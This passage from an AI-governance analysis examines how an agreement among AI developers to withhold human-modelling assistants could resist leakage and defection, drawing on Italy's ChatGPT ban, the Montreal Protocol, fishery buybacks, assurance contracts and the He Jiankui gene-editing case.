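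Nobody knows how much harm widely available human models would do. Experience with hacking offers a rough comparison, though an update can't fix people's susceptibility to manipulation as it can fix a software flaw. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He said GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed a month after its release. A wave of serious software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in a controlled test.

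### Rules that stop at a border

Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving an activity, or pretending to move it, so that looser rules apply. If a law binds only developers based in a country, they can relocate. If it binds everyone who serves customers there, relocating doesn't help, but the customers can pretend to be abroad.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is the best-studied example. Its data protection authority, the Garante, imposed the ban on March 31 after a data breach, partly because OpenAI had not told people enough about how it used their data (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The service became unavailable to browsers with an Italian IP address, which shows roughly where a device is (Freshfields, *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted*). A virtual private network (VPN) gets around such a block by sending traffic through another country.

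In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Search and network data showed a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship, so they concluded that people had adapted quickly.

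A 50% fall seems very large for a product that was four months old, and part of it may have other causes. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity immediately fell by only 8.7% in one sample. It also points out that people who got around the ban make the average effect look smaller. If 40% of programmers got around it, for instance, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 14.5% for the rest. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that runs on OpenAI's models, stayed available, so some programmers didn't need a VPN.

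Italy could not keep people from using a product that was legal in neighboring countries. Under a restriction agreement, A wouldn't sell its assistant anywhere, so a VPN would only give people access to C's.

The ban gave Italy influence over OpenAI. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI offered to cooperate about a week after the ban began. The Garante restored access on April 28 because the company had responded to its concerns. A large commercial supplier wants to keep its customers, so a government that controls access to them can demand changes.

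American developers also block whole regions themselves. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in mainland China, and it tightened the block on software developers there in July 2024. Chinese companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), immediately offered the affected customers free use and help with switching. This leakage happened within days and brought local suppliers customers they might otherwise have had to win on quality.

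Existing laws on human-like AI allow the products to be sold. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate human personality and form emotional ties with users. Providers would have to remind people that they are talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours and avoid emotional manipulation. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the bot isn't human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

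These laws apply to services for people in the country or state, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its headquarters. They also suggest that China and American states share some of the concern behind a restriction agreement. But the Chinese draft covers services for the public in China, so it would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights for people elsewhere.

### Amodei's limit

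Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Berkowitz reports that Amodei thinks that until coordination with authoritarian governments works, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slow down by more, Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei fears that these projects would be less careful and that China could come to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

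The limit is tight. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, but the open-weight lag, which is only a rough guide to America's lead over China, is three to seven months. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he imagined the United States being two years ahead and spending six months of that lead on safety.

Members would lose their lead over outsiders more slowly under a restriction agreement than under a pause. If members lose half their revenue and halve their research computing, their technical progress in Tadepalli's model slows to 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of its former speed. If outsiders advance at the members' old speed, a three-month lead lasts 3/(1 − 0.73), or about 11 months, and a seven-month lead lasts a little over two years. Outsiders might advance faster if they gain the members' former customers,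 or more slowly without the members' models to copy.

Lifland (2026), one of several critics of the limit, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research first, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

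Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it should lead in. China could have better factories and robots while the United States has better models, and a small advantage on a test doesn't win a war. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might tempt China to act while it still can. His question is useful for a restriction agreement because members would give up their lead in assistants while trying to keep it in technical work. How much they would lose militarily depends on how much drones, cyberattacks or propaganda rely on models of humans.

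Leavy objects from the opposite side that China already leads in open-weight models, and that slowing down would help it supply the developing world. Restricting assistants would make this worse by removing the American alternative. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that the usual safety rules cost 1% or 2%, which is little compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing. This defends testing requirements well, but it doesn't support a restriction agreement, which would cost companies far more than 2%. The post also notes that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too.

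There is some opening for talks with China. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged American officials to use a September meeting with China to start discussing how both countries could slow AI development. Amodei has since welcomed plans for a hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents. Because China has drafted rules on human-like AI, emotional manipulation might be an easier first subject than the overall pace of development.

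### Ways to reduce leakage

Members can make it harder for outsiders to supply assistants, or make it more attractive for them to join.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it misses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access rules | Outsiders' sales in member countries | Downloads, VPNs and sales elsewhere | People lose every legal assistant |
| Chip export controls | New models and large hosting services | Weights that are already public | Slows outsiders' science too |
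| Trade measures | The profit from staying out | States that trade little with members | Retaliation |
| Minimum membership | The risk of starting with too few members | Suppliers that appear later | One company or state can block the start |

Market-access rules would bar outsiders from selling assistants to people in member countries. Suppose outsiders would otherwise pick up half of the forgone activity, with 60% of that half in member countries. If the rules stop 80% of the outsiders' activity in member countries, leakage falls from 50% to 26%. This is below one third, but the agreement in the base example would still survive a lag of at most one quarter. Members could raise the 80% by also regulating app stores, payment services and companies that host open-weight models. Banning open weights would be harder politically. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer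 of 2026 and decided against it.

Chip export controls act further up the supply chain. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Tarun Chhabra, who works for Anthropic, told the Senate that computing is the only important resource in which China meaningfully lags (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic credits export controls with protecting the US advantage, though the company benefits when its competitors are short of chips.

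Export controls can delay stronger models, but distillation lets a developer do more with fewer chips. The controls also block drug design, because it can use the same chips as training an assistant. A state that can't get chips for either use has little reason to join, so members should offer to lift the controls for states that accept the restriction and its inspections.

### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

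The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for trade measures. Its members agreed to cut production and use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Factories could have moved to countries that hadn't joined, so the treaty dealt with outsiders in stages:

1. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990.
2. They stopped exporting them to non-members in 1993.
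3. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.
4. They considered restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and decided that this was impractical.

A non-member that could show it was complying anyway was exempt, so the measures punished the activity and not the refusal to sign.

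Suppose, using invented numbers, that C gets 30 per quarter by staying out and selling assistants, and would get 22 by joining. If being excluded from members' markets reduces the payoff from staying out by 10, to 20, C does better to join. The threat grows as more states join, because C would lose access to more customers by staying out.

South Korea, a major exporter of appliances, joined in 1992, probably in part to protect its exports. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The trade measures were only part of the reason, since companies also found affordable substitutes for CFCs and a fund helped poorer countries pay for them.

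For assistants, the first stage corresponds to blocking C's service, and the third to refusing phones or cars with C's assistant built in. Customs officers could check the phones and cars. The fourth would mean refusing software written with C's help, which would be even less practical than testing circuit boards. The largest difference is that anybody can send a model's weights over the internet, while smuggling CFCs requires a ship or a truck.

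Members could instead threaten to restrict trade in unrelated goods. This would put more pressure on a state that refused to control its developers, but a country as large as China could retaliate, for instance by withholding minerals that chipmakers need. Broad sanctions are also harder to justify under international trade law than a ban on the restricted product.

### Wait until enough members have joined

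The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricts, had ratified it. A restriction agreement could have a similar condition, so that A doesn't give up its assistant while most of its rivals keep theirs.

The ten-company example gives a rough idea of the right minimum number of members. Each member contributes 1.2 to the avoided harm. If a share λ of this is lost to leakage, k members get 10 + 1.2k(1 − λ) each, which has to be more than 18. Without leakage, seven members are enough. With 20% leakage the agreement needs nine, and with 30% it needs all ten. In practice, leakage would fall as more companies joined, because fewer would be left to take over the business.

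Current market share is a poor basis for the minimum, because an outsider with 5% of the market could expand quickly once the members left it. It would be better to count everyone who could build a competitive assistant within a year, including developers of open-weight models.

A high minimum also gives a lot of bargaining power to the last companies to sign. If the agreement needs all ten companies, any one of them can refuse until the other nine pay it to join.

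## Pay members to stay in

A company that can hold out for money before it signs can also threaten to leave later. Some members will need payment even if they never bargain for it, because they doubt that human models are dangerous and so gain little from the agreement. A side payment gives such a member money or another benefit for complying. The payment must outweigh the gain from cheating and stop when the member cheats.

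### How large the payment has to be

Suppose B values the avoided harm at only 4 per quarter, while A still values it at 12. B gets c = 10 + 4 = 14 by complying and n = 18 after a breakdown, so it prefers a breakdown. Let d = 40 and δ = 0.97 as before, with a detection lag of four quarters.

If B cheats, it gets 40 for four quarters and 18 from then on. Since δ⁴ is 0.8853, this is worth as much as a steady

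40 × 0.1147 + 18 × 0.8853 = 20.52 per quarter.

Now let B receive a payment T in every quarter in which it appears to comply. If the other members recover everything they paid during a breach, B complies when 14 + T ≥ 20.52, so T has to be about 6.5. If B keeps the payments it received before it was caught, cheating brings in 40 + T for four quarters. The condition becomes

14 + T ≥ 20.52 + 0.1147T,

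and T has to be about 7.4.

In general, if a member must return the payments it received while cheating, the payment must satisfy T ≥ (n − c) + (d − n)(1 − δ^L). The first term, 4 in this case, keeps B from leaving openly. The second term, about 2.5, offsets what B would gain by cheating in secret and grows with the detection lag L. If B keeps the payments it received before being caught, the whole sum must be divided by δ^L.

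| Detection lag | T if payments are recovered | T if the cheat keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 quarters | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 8 quarters | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 12 quarters | 10.7 | 15.5 |

Members can recover payments most reliably if a third party holds the money in escrow and releases each payment after four quarters, provided the inspectors have found no breach. The account has to pay interest at B's discount rate, about 3% a quarter. Otherwise, each payment loses value for B while it is held, and T goes back up to 7.4 (though the payers also part with the money a year later).

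Paying B a lump sum would be a mistake. A payment of 6.5 per quarter forever is worth about 217 today, but once B has received the 217, it again gets 14 for complying and 20.52 for cheating, so it cheats.

A alone can't afford to pay B enough to stay in the agreement. Their combined payoff is 36 whether both comply (22 + 14) or the agreement breaks down (18 + 18), so there is no joint gain to share. More members like A would help, but each can contribute only about 1.7 per quarter before cheating becomes more attractive for it too. If the payoffs otherwise stay the same, it takes four such members to support one like B, or five without escrow. In a group of ten, eight could support two reluctant members, but seven couldn't support three without money from outside the group.

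### Six ways to pay

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | How companies or states could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled revenue | Members with high technical income | Members that give up the most | A quarterly audit | Hiding income in subsidiaries |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Governments, charities, health services | Whoever delivers the result | An agreed scientific test | Lobbying for easy targets |
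| Buyout of an assistant business | Governments | The owners | Closure of the business | Building an assistant in order to sell it, or starting another |
| Shared computing or models | Members with spare capacity | Members or states that have little | A passed inspection | Training an assistant on the shared chips |
| Windfall clause | Companies with enormous profits | The public, or compliant members | Profit above a threshold | Moving profits on paper |
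| International benefit-sharing | Rich states and their developers | States that accept the restriction | Joining, then complying | Threatening to build assistants to get a better offer |

Pooling weakens the incentive to do good technical work. If ten members each put half of their technical income into a pool and divide it equally, a member keeps only 55 cents of each extra dollar it earns.

Prizes and purchase commitments avoid this problem because they pay for results. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines. A similar promise for new antibiotics would give members income from work they are allowed to do, and buyers would get something they want anyway. But if a company can win the money whether or not it sells an assistant, the prize adds the same amount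 to c, d and n, so it doesn't affect the company's decision. Only companies that have passed their recent inspections should therefore be eligible.

Members that share technical models should offer them as a hosted service and keep the weights private, because in the earlier example anyone with the weights could convert a human-blind model into an assistant for about $30,000 of computing. Shared chips need the same monitoring as a member's own chips.

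The windfall clause is the most precisely specified of these proposals. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share depends on how a company's profit compares with gross world product, the output of the whole world economy:

- nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world product
- 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1%
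- 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above that.

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion. If the company has a 1% chance of ever earning that much and would then owe the same sum every year, the promise's expected cost today is about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

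The promise is easy to sign because its expected cost is low, but that also makes it nearly useless as a side payment. World product is now well over $100 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $100 billion or so of annual profit, but B needs its 6.5 every quarter from the start. The clause also doesn't reward restraint, since a signatory owes the same whether or not it sells assistants. It could still reassure states that fear one company will end up with most of the world's wealth, if they trust that company's accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting.

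Proposals for international benefit-sharing are less definite. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three approaches: sharing resources, access or profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI technology could draw in states that are not at the forefront of development, and might also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The market-share motive would be weaker under a restriction agreement, because the agreement takes the most popular product off the market.

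A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), commits each state to work in good faith towards "effective measures" for distributing AI's benefits globally. Its article on sharing those benefits doesn't specify an amount, a date or a link to compliance, so a state deciding whether to join could hardly count on it. The Montreal Protocol's members had the same problem in the 1980s and solved it by setting up a fund.

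### What the Multilateral Fund bought

In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Members decide the budget every three years, after an expert panel estimates the need. The budget grew from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026, according to the Multilateral Fund.

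By 2025 contributors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had paid out $3.90 billion. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* counts 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries, with 86% of the projects complete. It credits the Fund with ending the use and production of 510,094 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. The Fund therefore paid out about $7,600 per tonne, although cheaper substitutes and trade penalties would have ended some of this use anyway.

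The Fund now also pays for cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. It has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023.

The Fund has also had failures. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in foam, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Fund had already paid China to close its CFC plants, so it had little left to withhold. Detection took about six years even though anyone can sample the atmosphere, and inspectors have no comparable way to find hidden assistants.

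A refrigerator maker could also switch to another coolant and keep selling refrigerators, so one payment was often enough. A company that gives up assistants has no substitute to sell to the same customers, so it loses that income for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Fishing boats that came back

Governments have often paid fishermen to give up their boats, and these buybacks are good evidence on whether a business stays closed. In the 1990s the American government spent $24.4 million buying 79 New England boats that had caught 19% of the region's groundfish, such as cod and haddock. According to GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, 62 previously inactive boats then began catching groundfish. Their capacity, measured by length, tonnage and engine power, was more than two thirds of what the government had bought.

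In 1998 the newly active boats actually caught only about 10% as much as the 79 bought-out boats had, and sellers who had bought other boats with their buyback money added another 5%. So most of the reduction was still in place after a couple of years, but it could easily have disappeared, because 691 of the fishery's 1,763 permits had no catch in 1996 and the buyback retired only 79 permits. The buyback also let sellers keep fishing. Nearly half of those surveyed were still catching groundfish, and others had moved to lobster, which was also overfished.

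A buyback in the Bering Sea lasted better. The government and the local industry paid $90.2 million for nine of the 30 factory trawlers fishing for pollock, and the law barred new ones. The owners of the other 21 formed a cooperative that guaranteed each of them a share of the catch, so they no longer had to race for fish. The cooperative voluntarily withdrew four more trawlers.

For assistants, the inactive permits correspond to companies that could build an assistant but haven't. If a government bought out OpenAI's consumer business and left entry open, it would mostly be making room for these companies. The same problem arises across borders. *Buybacks in Fisheries* notes that an Italian buyback simply allowed other states to expand. A buyout should therefore come after the ban on new assistants, and it should require the seller to delete its models and user data.

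The payments could be set by auction, as they were in the 2003 buyback of Pacific coast groundfish boats. Owners named the sum they would accept, and the government ranked their bids by past revenue per dollar asked. It accepted 91 of 108 bids for $46 million and permanently barred those boats from commercial fishing. In *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*, Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) estimate that over seven years the remaining boats gained $4.66 for every dollar they paid in fees towards the buyback, although boats in ports where few others had left gained almost nothing.

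Those fees repaid a loan that covered $36 million of the $46 million. The remaining fishermen could afford them because they caught the fish that the others had left. Members of a restriction agreement can't fund payments this way, because they all leave the assistant market. The companies that profit from their exit are outsiders such as C, which have no reason to contribute.

### Threats, inflated claims and the size of the bill

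Paying reluctant members gives every member a reason to seem reluctant. If A could convince the others that it values the avoided harm at 4 rather than 12, it would receive 6.5 per quarter instead of contributing 1.7. It might also enlarge its assistant business before the negotiations to make its sacrifice look bigger.

Companies have responded to payments in this way before. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, some chemical plants could earn credits by destroying the greenhouse gases they produced as waste. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian plants had increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels when they could earn more credits by producing more of it. Strabo and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches a similar conclusion about fishing, where owners who expect a buyout have a reason to invest in more capacity now.

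A control date deals with the second kind of abuse. The Pacific managers based future fishing quotas only on catches up to 2003, so nobody could get a larger quota by fishing more after that. Payments to members could likewise depend on audited revenue from before anyone proposed the scheme.

But no audit can establish how much a company worries about manipulation. Members could remove the reason to pretend by paying everyone the same, but paying ten companies 6.5 each costs 65 per quarter, compared with 13 for paying only the two reluctant ones. Equal payments would also need outside money, because if members funded them, each would on average get back only what it had put in.

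Companies may also exaggerate what they give up. Donors to the Multilateral Fund have complained about inflated estimates for years. In July 2026 the expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the panel had calculated the cuts from each country's baseline, not its actual consumption, and the United States accused it of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". The panel later lowered its range slightly, to $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026).

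The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed in November on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier. The leftover money supports the donors' complaint. But the new contributions come to less than a third of even the panel's lowest estimate, so a member that relies on such a fund must also worry that donors will lose interest.

An auction can reveal the lowest price sellers would accept, but only if they compete. The Pacific programme could turn down 17 boats. If an agreement needs every leading developer, it can't turn any of them down, so each can demand more than the least it would accept.

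The payments could exceed any realistic budget. Suppose the 18 that B earns after a breakdown stands for OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion a quarter. Then keeping one such company in would cost 6.5, or $3.6 billion, every quarter, which is about five times the Multilateral Fund's next three-year budget. This overstates the immediate loss, because OpenAI would save a lot of money by closing ChatGPT. But its owners would also want compensation for the large profits they expect later. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so compensating its owners for even a tenth of that value would cost 34 times everything countries have ever pledged to the Multilateral Fund.

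Members should therefore try cheaper measures first. Cutting the detection lag from four quarters to one reduces B's payment from 6.5 to 4.7. Research that persuaded B to value the avoided harm at 8 instead of 4 would reduce the payment to 2.5. Inspectors and experiments cost far less than $3.6 billion a quarter. Side payments make sense for one or two members that remain unconvinced, but they can't support an agreement that most members would rather leave.

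Pooling revenue by private contract would also risk antitrust lawsuits, so a public fund that collects a levy under a statute would be safer.

### Promises that bind only when enough others sign

Some companies may need reassurance more than money. Under an assurance contract, a promise takes effect only if enough others make it too. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A resident gets 900 if everybody helps build it and 950 if the others build it without him. He gets −100 if he alone works and 0 if nobody does.

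The resident may stay at home because he fears wasting his effort on a dike that the others never finish, or because he hopes to enjoy their dike for free. If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people have signed up, the −100 for wasted effort becomes 0 and the first reason disappears, but he can still get the 950 by free-riding. If work will start only when everybody has signed up, his refusal stops the project, so he can't free-ride either.

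An assurance contract would work the same way in the stag-hunt example, where A otherwise has to be at least 75% confident in B. If A's signature binds it only when B also signs, A gets 22 if B signs and 18 if B refuses. A would also get 18 by refusing, so it loses nothing by signing, however little it trusts B.

If d is 40, the contract still gets A to sign, but it doesn't stop A from cheating afterwards, so inspections and penalties are still needed. It also has no effect on a company that values the avoided harm at 4, because that company would rather have 18 than 14 even if it were certain that everyone else would comply.

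Anthropic's conditional promise to slow down has the same gap. *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that continues while others pause could take the lead. It adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic's promise does not specify these, so it expresses willingness to slow down but is not yet a contract.

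*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more exact version for employees. Researchers would promise to stop improving AI models for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every leading laboratory promised the same. Their names would stay secret until enough had promised, so that no one had to speak up alone. But once the pledge took effect, nothing would force them to stop work, and they could still lose their jobs and, in some cases, their visas.

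Even a good assurance contract can fail because everyone expects it to. If A thinks B will refuse, A gains nothing by signing and may not bother. Tabarrok's solution, the "dominant" assurance contract, pays each signer a bonus if too few others sign. With a bonus of 1, A gets 19 by signing if B refuses, compared with 18 if A also refuses. A foundation or government could offer the bonus and would pay nothing if the agreement took effect. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) mentions an experiment in which such contracts increased contributions to public goods.

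The bonus works less well when nobody knows how much each party values the result. In one of Tabarrok's examples with hidden valuations, the contract succeeds only half the time. A company that values the avoided harm at 4 might also sign just to collect the bonus if it thought success was less than 20% likely.

Requiring fewer signatures, such as seven out of ten, prevents any single company from holding out for money, but gives each company a reason to wait and hope that seven others will sign.

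## Test the design against the moratorium on editing human embryos

Nearly all scientists have refrained from making genetically edited babies without payment, a contract, inspectors or a global treaty. He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, broke the norm in 2018, and nobody has announced another such birth since his experiment. This restraint is probably the most encouraging precedent for a restriction agreement, but how far it applies depends on why the other scientists held back.

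### The rules before 2018

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or an embryo and then starting a pregnancy, so the child may pass the change on to descendants. The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen point and relies on the cell to repair the cut in the desired way. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place and may edit only some of an embryo's cells (mosaicism). Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't confirm that the rest are correct. Inspectors of AI models have a similar problem when they infer what a model can't do from a sample of tasks.

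In December 2015, American, British and Chinese academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), supported laboratory research, including on embryos, but opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The organisers also wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis" (quoted in Relias Media, *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*). They didn't name anyone to decide when their conditions had been met.

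The statement was not binding, and national laws differed. Britain and Germany made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 1997 European convention prohibited heritable editing in the roughly 30 countries that had ratified it. Since 2015, a rider that Congress attaches to each year's US spending law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos. China had prohibited the practice in 2003 regulations but had no criminal law that dealt with it specifically.

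### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui, then an associate professor in Shenzhen, wanted to make children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus normally uses to enter cells. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that, according to the court record, his team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies. The medical need was weak because clinics could already wash sperm to avoid passing on the virus.

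The forbidden act was mostly defined well enough. Putting an edited embryo into a woman's body is a distinct event, and Chinese regulations clearly prohibited it. But a 2017 report by the American academies had said that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui treated this as encouragement. A restriction agreement that allows exceptions should therefore name the body that grants them, so that A can't decide for itself that it qualifies.

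Detection failed badly. The ethics review relied on paperwork the team could forge, and the doctors who implanted the embryos didn't know they were edited, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. Several American scientists knew more. Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard about He Jiankui's plan early in 2018, objected strongly and assumed he had changed He's mind. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of a pregnancy that April. Emails obtained by AP show that Mello disapproved and asked to be left out of it, but he remained an adviser for months. Nobody had required these scientists to report the experiment or given them an obvious place to do so. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report such work. Members of a restriction agreement would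 need one too, open to suppliers and advisers as well as employees.

The births became public on November 25, 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Within hours, AP published its own story and He Jiankui released videos announcing the birth of twin girls. He had been preparing to publicise the work, so the system detected it only when he was nearly ready to announce it himself. Chinese investigators later dated the recruitment to March 2017, so the detection lag was about 20 months, or nearly seven quarters.

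Three days later he presented his data at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. One twin had changes in both copies of CCR5 and the other in only one, and none of the changes matched the natural mutation that protects people from HIV. The organisers called the work irresponsible. In their *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018), they restated the 2015 position but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

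China punished He Jiankui quickly, though it had to stretch the law a little. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice, a charge prosecutors normally bring against people who treat patients without a licence. One colleague received two years and another a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. The trial was closed to the public, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, so outsiders know the evidence mainly from official summaries. Jurisdiction was the most effective safeguard, because the experiment took place in a country willing and able to prosecute it.

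Little is known about the children. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* reports that the existence of the third was confirmed only at the trial. After his release, He Jiankui told NPR that the twins were healthy but declined to give details (Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025)). No independent doctor has published an examination of them, and there is no proof that the edit protects them from HIV.

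### A moratorium that nobody signed

*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, March 2019) asked governments to promise not to allow clinical use of such editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Its 18 signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR. After that period, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries for about two years, and established broad support at home. *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (Getz and Dellaire, 2019) points out that the proposal did not cover laboratory research or treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells.

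Critics replied that He Jiankui had acted in secret and against a clear consensus, so a moratorium wouldn't have stopped him (BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*). They were probably right about him, but a moratorium can still deter people who need investors, hospital partners or a government licence, and most companies need all three. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, also criticised the proposal. The American and British academies set up a commission to work out scientific and ethical standards instead, and governments never adopted the moratorium.

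The next test came in June 2019, when Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, told *Nature* that he wanted to implant embryos whose CCR5 gene he had edited. He later switched to a gene that causes deafness and looked for deaf couples who would otherwise have only deaf children. Unlike He Jiankui, he announced his plans in advance and said he would ask for permission. The Russian health ministry called clinical use premature, and Rebrikov has not reported a pregnancy. Open defectors are therefore much easier to stop than secret ones if someone has the authority to refuse them permission.

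China closed the gap in its criminal law in March 2021, and anyone who implants an edited embryo can now go to prison for up to seven years in the most serious cases. In July 2026 Japan passed a law that sets a maximum prison sentence of ten years and requires researchers to submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before they start, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). A similar waiting period before large training runs would give inspectors time to examine the data.

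The scientific consensus also lasted. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, said that researchers had not shown the technique to be safe or effective and that the policy debate was unfinished. In May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global ban (Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*). Their members sell treatments for patients who have already been born, so a scandal over edited babies could hurt their business, while a ban would cost them little.

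The Guardian (2026) reports that 70 countries had laws against heritable editing by late 2026, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that no country's law explicitly allowed it. This leaves well over 100 countries without a specific law. The law is unclear in South Africa, for example, where the research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 and lawyers still disagree about whether a ban on reproductive cloning covers editing. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports on an article by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, who want enforceable international rules before the technology reaches clinics.

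### The start-ups

In August 2025, Cathy Tie's company Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, became the first to say publicly that it wanted to create gene-edited babies. "We want to be the company that does this in the light," she told NPR (Michigan Public (2025)). That autumn, Preventive announced almost $30 million in funding to study whether heritable editing can be done safely, the largest known investment in the field. Its backers reportedly include Sam Altman of OpenAI (KTVU, *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*).

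According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Manhattan Genomics and a third company, Bootstrap Bio, both closed within months, citing money problems and internal conflict. Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which was testing its method in cells in September 2026 (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making*). None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy.

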